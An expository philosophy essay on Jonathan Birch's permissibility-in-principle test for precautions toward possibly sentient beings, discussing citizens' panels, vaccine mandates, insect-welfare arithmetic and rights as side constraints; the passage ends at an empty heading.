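# The permissibility-in-principle test for precautions toward possibly sentient beings

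## Why precautions for possibly sentient beings need limits

The permissibility-in-principle test is a way of deciding which protective measures deserve discussion when it is uncertain whether a being can suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) proposed it in *The Edge of Sentience* as the first of four tests for such measures. The book covers people left unresponsive by a brain injury, human fetuses, neural organoids (brain models grown from human stem cells), other animals, and AI systems. In all these cases people may cause suffering without knowing it, and a measure against that risk can be too weak or too demanding.

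If a government banned every pesticide solely because insects may be able to suffer, it would lower the risk of making insects suffer, but it would also make it harder to grow food for humans, who we know can suffer. Birch raises this example, along with giving up driving and letting ants roam the kitchen, because readers who agree to take insects seriously will reasonably wonder how far precautions must go.

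The sheer number of insects makes the worry worse. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review of Birch's book and two others, put it at about ten million trillion, and ask what follows if each insect has even a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Multiplied out, that is ten trillion humans' worth of feeling, more than a thousand times the actual human population. Anyone who accepts the premise, and who thinks moral concern should simply follow the total, would have to put insects ahead of people in a great many decisions. (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no stand on whether to accept that conclusion or to reject the premises that lead to it.)

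### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch uses "sentience" to mean the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Some writers use the word more broadly, for the capacity for any subjective experience, including one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sentience does not require much intelligence. A being can be sentient without being able to reflect on its experiences or understand that others have them too.

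Nobody can currently settle which beings are sentient, and Birch does not expect further research to settle it conclusively. He therefore asks which beings are sentience candidates, a question that existing evidence can answer. A being qualifies if it meets two conditions. The evidence must make its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the being. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Sentience need not be likely, but being unable to rule it out is not enough, because the science is so immature that everything would then qualify.

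To judge what is realistic, Birch surveys the theories with reasonable evidence behind them. On the strictest theory, sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have. On the most generous, it requires only a midbrain or a structure that does a similar job, such as the central complex in an insect's brain. A patient whose brain has died does not qualify under even the most generous theory. On Birch's reading of the evidence, the candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, lobsters and adult insects.

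Spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematode worms do not yet qualify as sentience candidates. Birch calls them investigation priorities because more research could plausibly establish that they are candidates, and human activity already affects them in ways that might then call for precautions. They have a separate category because, if nobody knows what distresses a spider, nobody can tell whether a given measure would spare it distress, so the urgent task is to find out.

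Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question where Birch draws the line. He dismisses as speculation the idea that all living things feel but allows theories that locate sentience in the midbrain, and they find it unclear why those theories are not speculation too. Birch partly concedes the point, describing the decision to count adult insects but not larvae as a judgement call that other expert panels could make differently.

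The exact line for candidacy matters less to the question of limits than one might expect, because candidacy does not commit anyone to a particular measure. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) argues that once a being is a candidate, it is negligent not to consider precautions, but people could still decide to do nothing. Birch allows that if dust mites turned out to be candidates, people might find no proportionate way to help them.

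### The duty to avoid gratuitous suffering

Birch starts from a minimal duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. He wanted a duty that utilitarians, Kantians, animal rights theorists and followers of the major religions could all accept for their own reasons.

What this duty requires then depends largely on the meaning of "gratuitous". Birch applies the word to two kinds of case. In the first, no reasonable ethical view defends the activity (torturing an animal for fun, say), and the only proportionate response is to stop. In the second, at least one reasonable view defends the activity, as with farming and animal research, but the people engaged in it take less care than is proportionate. To judge whether the suffering of insects in a sprayed field is gratuitous, we must therefore already know what precautions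 it would be proportionate to ask of the farmer, so we cannot use the duty to work out what those precautions are.

Other writers have proposed wordings that seem to fill this gap. In the 1990s the theologian Michael Banner proposed, among other principles, that people should minimise justified harms to animals as far as is reasonably possible, and the philosopher Federico Zuolo has more recently defended something similar. Birch objects that it is always reasonably possible to stop what you are doing. People could stop farming animals, experimenting on them or driving, but there is no consensus that they must. A duty to do everything reasonably possible would make the pesticide ban easy to justify. If the duty is instead to take proportionate steps, people need only do enough, given how strong their reasons for the activity are and what the evidence suggests about the severity and duration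 of the suffering. Birch admits that "enough" is vague and expects people to disagree about it outside the clear cases.

### From the precautionary principle to proportionality

People who want action against an unproven risk often appeal to the precautionary principle. In an influential 1992 version for environmental policy, the United Nations declared that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. Others later applied the principle to public health.

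*Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (Birch 2017) adapts that principle to animals. Birch thought the general principle too vague to help with particular cases and turned it into two rules. The first sets a low bar for evidence. If sound experiments find one credible indicator of sentience in one species, lawmakers should treat that species' whole order as sentient. For example, hermit crabs trade off the quality of a shell against the strength of the electric shock they receive inside it, and Birch took this as sufficient evidence for all decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The second rule is that lawmakers should aim to bring every animal that clears the bar within the scope of animal protection law.

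Birch deliberately left open how much protection the animals should then get. The main limit he set was that the means should be cost-effective compared with other feasible means. This limit is weak because cost-effectiveness helps in choosing the least costly way to reach a goal, but not in deciding whether the goal justifies the cost. Birch's position in 2017 was that once the evidence was sufficient, nobody should delay action to weigh the goal against other policy goals. Taken literally, that could permit a total pesticide ban if the goal were to end the poisoning of insects and no less costly means would achieve it. In a commentary on Birch's work that year, the philosopher Colin Klein urged him to think more about proportionality. Birch writes in the 2024 book that Klein was right.

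While preparing a law on animal sentience, the UK government commissioned a review of two groups of invertebrates, the decapods and the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria, such as whether an injured animal behaves as though it values painkillers. They had high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven of the criteria and that true crabs met five. Their central recommendation was that UK animal welfare law should treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient. LSE announced on 19 November 2021, in *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings*, that the government had agreed to extend its bill to both groups. The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

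Birch and colleagues targeted particular ways of treating the animals. For example, they wanted to ban boiling decapods alive without effective stunning wherever a more humane method is available, and to ban selling live decapods to untrained handlers. More generally, they called for "proportionate steps". Birch later gave a general account in the book of what makes a step proportionate.

Birch's main argument for leaning towards caution, also in the book, is that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do it terrible harm, while the harm from treating an unfeeling thing as if it were sentient is often smaller and easier to control. But he adds that almost anything, from the tiniest gesture to an outrageously costly programme, counts as erring on the side of caution, so the advice is incomplete without a way to choose among precautions.

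Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong go further and argue that caution can support opposite policies, depending on what one most wants to avoid. A cautious person who is most worried about hurting fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence of fish pain, while one who is most worried about harming the people who catch, sell and eat fish, or restricting their liberty, will leave fishing alone until the evidence is strong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find a rival precautionary rule in John Stuart Mill's work, on which freedom is the default and whoever wants to restrict it bears the burden of proof.

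This seems right about general appeals to caution, and it exposes a limit in Birch's argument from unequal risks. That argument is strong when the precaution demands little. If crabs turn out to feel nothing, stunning them before boiling will have wasted a little money and effort. The argument weakens as the burden grows, and it may fail altogether for a ban on all pesticides, since the harm to humans would be neither small nor easy to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that Birch would agree, because severe restrictions on liberty might not count as proportionate in his scheme. If so, the limits on precautions depend mainly on his method for judging proportionality.

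### The four tests and the citizens' panel

Birch breaks proportionality down into four tests, which he abbreviates as PARC and applies in this order:

- Permissibility-in-principle: the measure could, in the right circumstances, form part of an ethically permissible response.
- Adequacy: the measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, if no option can do that, by as much as any option that is permissible in principle.
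- Reasonable necessity: the measure imposes no harms or costs beyond those reasonably necessary to achieve adequacy.
- Consistency: people can reconcile the measure with their attitude to other risks, including any new risk that the measure itself creates, or can justify the departure from past practice.

Scientific experts decide whether a being is a sentience candidate, but Birch does not want them to decide what to do about it. He gives the example of the UK's scientific advisers, who recommended closing schools in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. In doing so, they implicitly judged that the expected harm to children mattered less than the expected harm from a shortage of intensive care beds. Birch objects that a small group settled a conflict of values for the whole country, with no democratic scrutiny of the weighting they used, though he does not claim that they judged wrongly.

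Birch would give that job to a citizens' panel, a randomly selected and representative group of the public. Before it meets, policy-makers and their scientific advisers draw up and publish a shortlist of feasible options. Stakeholders can force the panel to consider other feasible options. Birch added this safeguard after looking at Climate Assembly UK, where experts had chosen the options. As far as he could tell, its members never got to consider the Green Party's plan, which included a carbon tax of £500 per tonne.

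The panel has about 150 members, who begin by deciding whether to add others who can speak for affected groups, which may include animals and, in future, AI systems. They discuss in groups of 10 to 25 and vote together. Birch suggests giving one day to each test. Experts start the day by presenting the relevant facts and stay to answer questions, but the organisers encourage them not to share their personal views on the evaluative questions. After each test, the panel votes and sets aside the options that failed. Options that pass all four tests count as proportionate. The last two days of the six-day meeting are for final recommendations, which elected representatives may implement, amend or overturn.

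Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it hard to imagine such a panel acting boldly against entrenched human interests, so the procedure may be better at stopping precautions that demand too much than at catching those that do too little. Birch accepts some of that risk. If a panel decided after full deliberation that there should be no limit on torturing octopuses, he would accept its verdict as binding on public policy, but not on his private life. He thinks any informed panel would be very unlikely to decide this.

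The order of the tests also affects what the panel knows when it votes. For the permissibility vote, experts describe the rights an option would suspend and the other harms and costs it would probably bring. Their estimates of how much each option would reduce the risk come later, in the adequacy test, so the panel can discard an option before hearing how much suffering it might have prevented.

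## What Birch's first test asks and how it works

A precaution passes Birch's first test if it could form part of an ethically permissible response "in the right circumstances", judged by the public's shared values as the citizens' panel represents them. Panel members who vote to pass a precaution are not endorsing it, and may later find that it does too little or is too burdensome.

The test has a legal part and a moral part. Legal experts rule on whether the measure is compatible with international human rights law. The panel then votes on whether a lawful measure departs too far from shared moral values to be worth discussing.

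### The shortlist that comes before the test

The shortlist contains only options that officials consider feasible, so some are excluded before the panel meets. Birch wants a short list of detailed options. He notes that 99% of Climate Assembly UK agreed that forests and better forest management were a good idea, which gave the government little guidance. All the UK's political parties favoured forests at the 2019 election, but the Conservatives proposed planting 30 million trees a year and Labour 100 million. A panel has time to consider only a few options at that level of detail, so somebody has to cut the list beforehand.

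Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that if experts decide what goes on the list, this crucial first step is no longer democratic. The stakeholders' power to add options answers much of the objection, but they can add only feasible options, and people can disagree about feasibility for reasons that have little to do with engineering or money. An official who calls the Green Party's carbon tax infeasible may just mean that voters would hate it. Birch wants the panel to make judgements of that kind, but the list is drawn up before the panel meets.

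### What the lawyers can remove

Many human rights are qualified, meaning that a public authority may lawfully restrict them by proportionate means for a legitimate aim. Governments restricted several of these rights through lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Birch describes the lockdowns as lawful suspensions of rights. He thinks a few other rights, such as freedom from torture, hold in any emergency, and he would reject any precaution that violates one, whatever good it might do.

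If a proposal restricts a qualified right, the lawyers cannot say at the outset whether it is lawful, because that depends on whether the restriction is proportionate. The panel will need several more days to decide that, so Birch lets such proposals pass the first test. The lawyers remove only proposals that would be unlawful whatever the results of the later tests, so he concludes that "very few proposals should be excluded at this first stage".

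Birch gives the lawyers this job to save the panel's time. In his other tests, experts supply estimates and the panel decides, but here the lawyers can remove an option without a vote. He limits this power to options that are "straightforwardly incompatible with human rights", so an option that competent lawyers disagree about should go to the panel.

### The moral half and the vaccination example

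Birch illustrates the moral half with a panel on pandemic policy whose options include a coercive programme of mandatory vaccination. Experts report that the programme is potentially lawful, since a state can suspend the right to refuse medical treatment on public health grounds when this is proportionate. Birch writes that the panel might still find it deeply unethical, and might prefer to rule it out at once rather than spend time comparing it with the alternatives.

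During the COVID-19 pandemic, an honest expert could have told a panel little more than that a vaccine mandate was "potentially lawful". *Mandatory Vaccination during the Period of a Pandemic* (2021), a legal and ethical analysis for Europe, concludes that a proportionate mandate does not violate fundamental European law, but the mandate it defends imposes consequences on people who refuse rather than injecting them by force. In *Compulsory medical intervention versus external constraint in pandemic control*, Douglas, Forsberg and Pugh (2020) reported significant legal barriers to compulsory vaccination in England. They also argued that if England was ethically right to be so permissive about quarantine, isolation and lockdown, there is a case for being similarly permissive about compulsory treatment and vaccination.

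A panel would therefore need to know what would happen to somebody who refused the vaccine, because a person who would never accept forced injection might accept a fine. Savulescu (2020) lists possible penalties in *Good reasons to vaccinate*, including withheld benefits, fines, community service and loss of freedoms.

These details matter in real deliberation. Degeling, Leask and colleagues (2023), in *Public values to guide childhood vaccination mandates*, describe four Australian community juries, with 51 members in all, that considered whether governments should penalise parents who do not vaccinate their children. All four voted for mandates. The Canberra jury did so by 7 to 6, then voted against every penalty put to it: losing family assistance payments, exclusion from early education and exclusion from school. If Birch's panel voted on "mandatory vaccination" in general, it could likewise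 accept the idea and then find every version of it unacceptable.

The Canberra vote also raises a question about whose values count as shared. Birch would accept a final recommendation made by majority vote. If the same rule governs the first test, 76 members of a 150-person panel could remove an option that the other 74 wanted to discuss.

The moral half of the test matters more when the beings at risk are not human, because human rights law does not protect them. Suppose someone proposed to stop an insect species from suffering by exterminating it. The plan might not breach anyone's human rights, in which case the lawyers would have to let it through and only the panel could rule it out.

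### A procedure rather than a definition

Birch calls the four tests a "pragmatic analysis" of proportionality. He is proposing which questions a panel should discuss, and in what order, if people are to have confidence in the answer. He is not trying to define the word by giving conditions that all proportionate measures meet and no others do, and he doubts that ordinary words allow such definitions. Because the tests are a procedure and not a decision rule, he says, nobody can know their verdicts in advance.

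Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that this leaves the standards of proportionality "undertheorized and left to committee". They imagine a proposal to raze London to prevent the huge number of insect and other animal deaths there every year. An ordinary panel would surely not call this proportionate, but they ask why not.

Birch's procedure could reject the plan at several points. Officials could leave it off the shortlist. The lawyers would strike it out if it meant killing the residents, and if it meant moving them out first, the panel could still reject it on moral grounds. None of this explains what is wrong with the plan, so the complaint has some force. Birch would probably reply that explaining it is not his job. He thinks philosophers can clarify a conflict of values and propose ways to handle it, but have no special authority to settle it for everyone else.

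A procedure still needs clear questions. In *The varieties of precaution*, a 2026 commentary on the book, the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki asks for a fuller explanation of how Birch's framework generates different recommendations in different cases. At the first test, some differences could come from the wording alone, because two panels with the same values and evidence could vote differently if they understood "permissible in principle" differently.

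### The strict and contextual readings

On a strict reading, a measure fails the first test only if no circumstances could justify it. On a contextual reading, it fails if it is morally unacceptable in the situation at hand.

Most of what Birch writes supports the strict reading. His phrases "in principle" and "in the right circumstances" both suggest that the panel should look beyond the present case. He also argues that a panel that has accepted school closures at the first three tests should still discuss them at the fourth, because they may severely harm children. So a measure can apparently pass the first test even if it may do severe harm.

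The vaccination example is harder to fit. Savulescu argues that the case for a mandate is strong if the threat to public health is grave, the vaccine is safe and effective, the mandate has a better balance of costs and benefits than the alternatives, and the level of coercion is proportionate. He was unsure whether COVID-19 met these conditions, but found it easy to imagine a "Superflu" that killed 10% of people across all ages and would certainly count as grave. States have also conscripted people to fight in wars, often at high risk of death, so it is difficult to maintain that no emergency could justify a compulsory injection. Anyone persuaded by this has to accept that mandatory vaccination passes the test on the strict reading, even if the current disease is mild. A panel that rejects the option immediately therefore seems to be judging it only for the current pandemic.

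It is possible to reconcile the example with the strict reading. The members might believe that nobody should ever have to accept a medical treatment, however deadly the disease, and Birch says only that a panel "might" object. But this does not seem to be why most people oppose mandates. The Australian jurors who voted against them worried that mandates would make some people less likely to vaccinate, would divide communities and would fall hardest on poorer families. Those are objections to the likely effects of a mandate, and different facts could answer them. (The evidence is limited, because Degeling and colleagues kept declared opponents of vaccination off the juries, partly out of concern for their safety. The juries may therefore have had too few members who object on principle.)

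The choice of reading would change which options a panel compares. Williams (2021), in *The Ethics of Selective Mandatory Vaccination for COVID-19*, argued that a mandate would be ethical for older people at the highest risk of severe disease, but that there would probably not be sufficient grounds to extend it to people at lower risk while knowledge of the disease and the vaccines remained limited. On the contextual reading, a panel that agreed with Williams could screen out a mandate for all adults and keep the one for older people. On the strict reading, both would pass, because a deadlier disease or a better-understood vaccine could justify the wider mandate, and the panel would have to find the fault in it later.

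The drawback of the strict reading is that the moral half of the test then rules out very little, because with enough imagination one can think of a catastrophe that would justify almost any lawful measure. Some people might even think it defensible to exterminate an insect species if its members lived in unrelieved agony. The panel could then spend days comparing options that nearly all its members find repugnant, and Birch introduced the moral veto partly to prevent this.

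The contextual reading saves time but risks turning the first test into hidden weighing. Savulescu's conditions largely overlap with the questions that Birch leaves for later. His adequacy test covers whether the vaccine works well enough, and his reasonable necessity test covers whether something less coercive would do. A member who decides that compulsion is unacceptable in this pandemic needs at least a rough view on both, but has to guess because the experts' estimates come only with the second test. The vote then records only that the option was impermissible, and members don't have to say how dangerous they thought the disease was or what they expected to work instead.

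This should worry Birch, because he opposes letting the value judgements inside a cost-benefit analysis dictate policy without proper scrutiny. A panel that weighs costs and benefits under the heading of permissibility makes its own value judgements just as hard to scrutinise. Early verdicts can also be unstable. When Degeling and colleagues polled their jurors at several points, support for mandates fell markedly in Canberra after deliberation and rose in the other three places.

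The strict reading therefore seems better for a panel, perhaps with a limit on how extreme a scenario members should imagine. They could ask whether compulsion would be justified if the disease proved as deadly as experts think it credibly could be. This would rule out options that only a far-fetched catastrophe could justify, without asking anyone to guess how bad the present threat is.

### How the first test changes the second

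The options that pass the first test also affect what counts as doing enough. Where an acceptable level of risk is "unachievable", the adequacy test requires only that a measure do as well as the best of those options.

In an example with invented figures, a company wants to farm a species that may be sentient, and the panel decides that a 5% risk of causing serious suffering would be acceptable. A ban would leave a 1% risk, because a few people might break it. Licensing would leave 10%, and a voluntary code of practice 25%.

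| Option | Remaining risk | Adequate if the ban passes the first test? | Adequate if the ban fails the first test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1% | Yes | Already removed |
| Licensing | 10% | No | Yes |
| Voluntary code | 25% | No | No |

If the panel admits the ban, the ban is the only adequate option because only it brings the risk below 5%. If the panel screens the ban out, no remaining option can reach 5%. The fallback then applies, and licensing becomes adequate because it leaves less risk than the voluntary code, even though that is still twice the risk the panel called acceptable. If licensing failed the first test too, the voluntary code would become adequate, with five times the acceptable risk.

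In general, the highest risk that a measure can leave while still counting as adequate is

$$\max\left(t,\ \min_{x \in P} r(x)\right)$$

where $t$ is the acceptable risk, $P$ is the set of options that passed the first test, and $r(x)$ is the risk that option $x$ would leave. Removing options from $P$ can raise the lowest remaining risk but can never reduce it. For a given acceptable level, then, excluding an option can lower the standard for the rest but cannot make it more demanding. Often it will make no difference. If licensing left a risk of only 4%, it would be adequate whether or not the panel had admitted the ban.

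This calculation takes "unachievable" to mean unachievable by any option that passed the first test. If Birch meant unachievable by any means, the fallback would not apply in the example, because the ban could have achieved the acceptable level. The panel would then have no adequate option to recommend, which is surely not what he intends.

Birch does not expect panels to have such exact figures because, he says, there is no agreement on precise probabilities at the edge of sentience. He wants experts to use standardised verbal labels and to state how confident they are. On a scale that UK officials commonly use, serious suffering would be a "remote chance" under the ban, "highly unlikely" under licensing and "unlikely" under the voluntary code. The first test would affect the second in the same way, as long as the panel could rank the options and say which labels it found acceptable.

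This also affects the third test, reasonable necessity. If the ban is the only adequate option, it is hard to call its burdens unnecessary. A member who dislikes the ban therefore has a reason to vote it out at the first test, before it becomes the only option left. The same member could instead let the ban through and argue at the second test that a 10% risk is acceptable. Licensing would then be adequate too, and the panel could reject the ban at the third test as more burdensome than necessary. Either way the panel ends up with licensing, but in the second case it has to say openly how much risk it will let the animals bear.

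## The case for ruling options out before weighing

A first screen changes the outcome only when it removes an option that would have passed the three later tests; otherwise it only saves time. Anyone who defends a firm screen therefore has to explain why a panel should sometimes give up a measure that would have done enough to protect beings that may be suffering, without imposing unnecessary burdens.

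Birch wants to save the panel's time, which is a good reason to skip options that nobody would ever recommend, but not to drop one that might have won. His appeal to absolute rights, the few that hold in any emergency, gives more support for dropping such an option. These rights include freedom from torture, slavery and medical experimentation without consent. He takes the list from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and relies on the fact that states have agreed to this treaty. Deeper reasons for treating any right as absolute have to come from other philosophers, who were not writing about his test.

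### What large numbers could justify

Birch cites an estimate that about 100 trillion insects live on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that they are sentient, and that a sentient insect's welfare matters 0.0001 times as much as a human's. Their expected weight, in humans, is then

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 0.0001 = 10^{9}$$

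or a billion people, roughly three times the US population.

Suppose that each insect takes a day to die from the poison and that, after both discounts, a day of dying this way counts the same as a day of slavery for a human. Spraying all the land once would then be as bad as a billion days of slavery, or about 2.7 million years. If enslaving a million people for a year to work the fields would make that round of spraying unnecessary, someone who only added up the suffering would have to prefer enslaving them.

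The total also depends heavily on the inputs. The estimate that Birch cites comes from a report for Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, but the charity's own summary, *Improving pest management for wild insect welfare* (2019), gives a figure 35 times higher, at 3.5 quadrillion insects. Birch's figure looks like a slip, because he quotes a density of 7,700 insects per square metre, which comes to more than 3 quadrillion over the 100 million acres that Wild Animal Initiative says farmers treat each year. With the higher figure, one round of spraying is as bad as 96 million years of slavery. Weighing would therefore favour a plan to enslave ten million people for a year on the charity's estimate, but not on Birch's.

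Most people would think that whether we may enslave ten million people should not depend on how many insects live in a field. With a firm screen it doesn't, because the lawyers would remove the plan whichever figure was used. Those who would weigh everything can reply that the plan would still be very unlikely to win, since paying willing workers would be far better and slavery has many other terrible effects. They are surely right, but the protection would then depend on the facts continuing to favour people, and the weight given to the insects can grow by a factor of 35 when somebody checks the source of an estimate.

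### Why one person's loss is not repaid by another's gain

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished two ways of caring about rights. One can treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimise violations, or treat rights as side constraints, which limit what anybody may do in pursuit of any goal. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning their homes, and an official could calm it by punishing someone he knows to be innocent. If his goal is to minimise violations, he should punish the innocent person, since the mob would otherwise violate many more rights, but he may not do so if rights are side constraints.

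The difference can arise in the cases Birch discusses. Suppose doctors could learn which unresponsive patients feel pain only by performing invasive experiments on ten of them without consent, and the results would save a thousand later patients from painful and degrading treatment. A rule that aimed to minimise violations would favour the experiments. Birch's rule would exclude them without any counting, so his absolute rights work as side constraints. His treatment of the right to life fits this too. He accepts that restricting research may deprive people of medical breakthroughs, and some of those people will presumably die, but he denies that the restrictions violate anyone's right to life. A rule that aimed to minimise deaths would have to count those deaths.

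Nozick accepts side constraints because people are separate. A person who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person gets the benefit. When a society imposes costs on some people so that others gain more, it uses those people for the others' benefit, because no larger being both suffers the cost and enjoys the gain. In the insect case, the billion is a total that no single being undergoes, whereas each enslaved person would undergo a whole year of slavery.

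This explains why a screen could reasonably remove even the option with the best total, but it may not show that the screen should be absolute. The separateness of persons could be a very strong reason against sacrificing someone and still be outweighed in a great enough disaster. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), complains that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick does argue against constraints with exceptions. If a friend lends you a tool on condition that you use it in a certain way only when the gain is large enough, he says, it is still a tool. By the same reasoning, a screen that allowed slavery once enough insects were at stake would still allow people to be treated as tools. Yet Nozick leaves open, in a footnote, whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic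 moral horror".

Nozick's constraints are also too broad for Birch's purpose. Nozick thought that the separateness of persons supported a general ban on aggression, and he was suspicious of forcing anyone to contribute to another's welfare. A test based on his full view would probably exclude tax-funded farm inspections as well as slavery, whereas Birch wants the first test to exclude very little. Birch can borrow the idea that some rights may not be traded off, but he needs another source for the list of those rights, and the treaty provides one.

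### Reasons that do not count

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason helps explain how a panel should regard suffering when it rules out a measure that would have prevented a great deal of it. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, retells Raz's example of Colin, who has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. A private school may be expensive, and Colin may worry about its effect on social justice. These are real considerations that might have decided the matter without the promise, but the promise excludes them from the decision rather than outweighing them.

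Raz thought that exclusionary reasons govern a person's motives. Critics objected that people can't choose which motives to act on, and Adams finds this objection decisive against Raz's version. On Adams's own account, an exclusionary reason prevents another reason from helping to justify a particular kind of choice. US courts treat evidence this way when the police obtained it by violating a defendant's rights. An illegally obtained confession may be reliable, but the jury has to ignore it. Adams gives another example, of a vegetarian looking at a hamburger. Making the burger tastier gives the vegetarian no more reason to eat it, because tastiness isn't relevant to the choice a vegetarian is making.

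If absolute rights exclude reasons in this way, the benefits to insects can be real and enormous without counting in favour of enslaving anyone, and a revised estimate of the number of insects doesn't change that. This is also the best defence of having the panel vote on permissibility before it hears the experts' estimates of risk reduction. When a measure violates an absolute right, those estimates are like an illegally obtained confession. They may be accurate, but the panel should not use them to justify the measure.

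The defence covers the legal half of the test. It covers the moral half on the strict reading, but not on the contextual one. On that reading, someone might object to compulsory vaccination because the present disease is mild. They think the benefits count but are too small, so they need estimates of those benefits.

Raz's account also allows for regret. A judge who applies a mandatory minimum sentence may see good reasons for leniency, and may be right to regret setting them aside. A panel could likewise rule out a measure, acknowledge that some beings may suffer as a result, and look harder for a permissible way to help them.

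*The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024) raises a different objection, that exclusionary reasons achieve nothing in practice that ordinary weighing could not. When binding rules conflict, one can weigh the values behind them. That may be true for a careful and honest individual. But when 150 people vote in public, it is hard to verify that they weighed the considerations properly, and fairly easy to see whether the panel recommended a measure on the prohibited list.

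### Options that nobody should consider

Bernard Williams writes in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that people need to be able to rely, as far as possible, on others not killing them or using them as a resource. A good way to secure this is to give certain considerations almost absolute priority, so that people reject some actions from the start. On this view, the screen does some good even if no panel ever uses it, because people know in advance that nobody will recommend enslaving them, whatever scientists discover about insects. They could not be so confident if their safety depended on a new calculation every time the evidence changed.

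But Williams also thought that the best way to rule out an action is often for it never to come to mind. He imagines a man in a discussion of how to deal with business or political rivals who says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but should set that aside from the start. The man's conclusion is right, but he would still make us uneasy. A panel that spends a morning debating whether to enslave farm workers, and then votes against it, seems to have gone wrong in a similar way.

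Some measures are so monstrous that they arguably shouldn't be considered at all, which is a real difficulty for a formal screen because it has to consider them in order to reject them. But a public body can't rely on nobody thinking of such measures. Stakeholders can add to the shortlist, so someone may propose one, and someone else then has to reject it. Having a lawyer strike it out without debate is probably the closest an open procedure can get to not considering it.

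In his earlier essay in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), Williams also suggests that once people start asking which disasters would justify a forbidden act, they may come to see those disasters as differing from ordinary situations only in degree. It will then seem irrational not to calculate in ordinary situations too. The strict reading of Birch's moral test carries this risk because it asks members to imagine circumstances that could justify a measure. Limiting them to scenarios that experts find credible would help somewhat. The legal half avoids the problem, because a lawyer can check whether a plan amounts to slavery without imagining a disaster that would excuse it.

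Williams did not believe in a list of acts that are wrong whatever the consequences. He did not see how anyone could have much faith in such a list without supposing it had supernatural backing. But he insisted that rejecting the list does not commit anyone to the view that everything depends on consequences. A person can think an act is wrong even when it would produce the best outcome, and still admit that some far more terrible situation would make it right.

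This more modest view seems sufficient for a screen, because a public procedure has to work in the situations that panels will plausibly face, not in every case a philosopher could invent. The risk that a panel will wrongly refuse to enslave people for the sake of insects seems tiny compared with the risk that it will approve something dreadful because of a mistaken estimate.

### Why Birch rejects a common currency

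The insect calculation also needs a way to compare welfare across species, and Birch doubts that anybody has one. Some of his colleagues at LSE favour the WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life-year, as a common unit for policy, similar to the quality-adjusted life-year that health officials use to compare treatments. If it worked for all beings at the edge of sentience, experts could call a precaution proportionate when it produced the most expected WELLBYs, and a citizens' panel would have little left to decide.

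Birch's main objection is that building such a unit involves contested values. Counting only how good or bad experiences feel assumes a broadly utilitarian view of what matters, which many people reasonably reject. Even if the measurements were perfect, experts who imposed the unit on everyone would be settling a conflict of values that citizens should settle democratically.

Researchers measure human well-being largely through questionnaires, which an octopus cannot fill in. Comparing species is also difficult. Birch asks whether a dog's WELLBY is worth the same as a human's or seven times as much. Perhaps the speed at which an animal experiences its life should matter, but nobody knows how to include it. He thinks that many exchange rates are possible and that we don't have enough reason to prefer any of them. The weight of 0.0001 in the insect example is no better supported than 0.000001,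 which would reduce the billion people to ten million.

Birch's objection is a good reason not to let the calculation alone determine policy. It is a weaker reason for a first screen, because a panel could reject the WELLBY and still compare every option using its own judgement, without ruling any out beforehand. Birch also allows cost-benefit analyses as evidence at the later tests. His objection does suggest that if the exchange rate can't be defended, nobody should be confident enough in the total to override a person's most basic rights.

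### Protection from the panel's majority

Birch wants the panel to represent the public, but a random sample can easily miss minorities. If a group makes up one in a thousand people, a random panel of 150 has an 86% chance of including none of its members. Even if one member is present, that person will sit in only one of the small discussion groups, so most of the panel will never deliberate with them.

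Birch's remedy is to let the panel co-opt more people from groups that a proposal would affect unusually severely, so that every discussion group includes someone who can speak for them. Relatives or recovered patients could speak for patients who cannot communicate. This is sensible, but the panel may decline to do it, and Birch acknowledges that the co-opted members will still be a minority when the panel votes. Elected politicians may not protect these groups either. Birch points out that democracies often neglect prisoners, children and immigrants who cannot vote, and that people with long-term disorders of consciousness are too few and too scattered to affect an election.

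A fixed right protects people such as unresponsive patients without requiring them to win a vote. If a majority of the panel wanted to experiment on these patients to benefit everyone else, the lawyers would remove the proposal, and the patients' relatives would not have to persuade 76 people.

Ruling options out before weighing seems to conflict only mildly with Birch's principle that a democratic society should resolve conflicts of values democratically, when the rights in question are few and states have bound themselves to respect them. Voting is supposed to be a fair way for people to settle disagreements, and it would hardly be fair to someone whom the winners could then enslave.

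But the argument supports only the legal half of the test. The moral half works by voting, so it doesn't protect a minority from a majority that finds a harsh measure acceptable. It can even rule out an option that a small group urgently needs, if most panel members find it repugnant. It also doesn't protect the animals, whom Birch would leave to the panel's judgement.

### What still gets through

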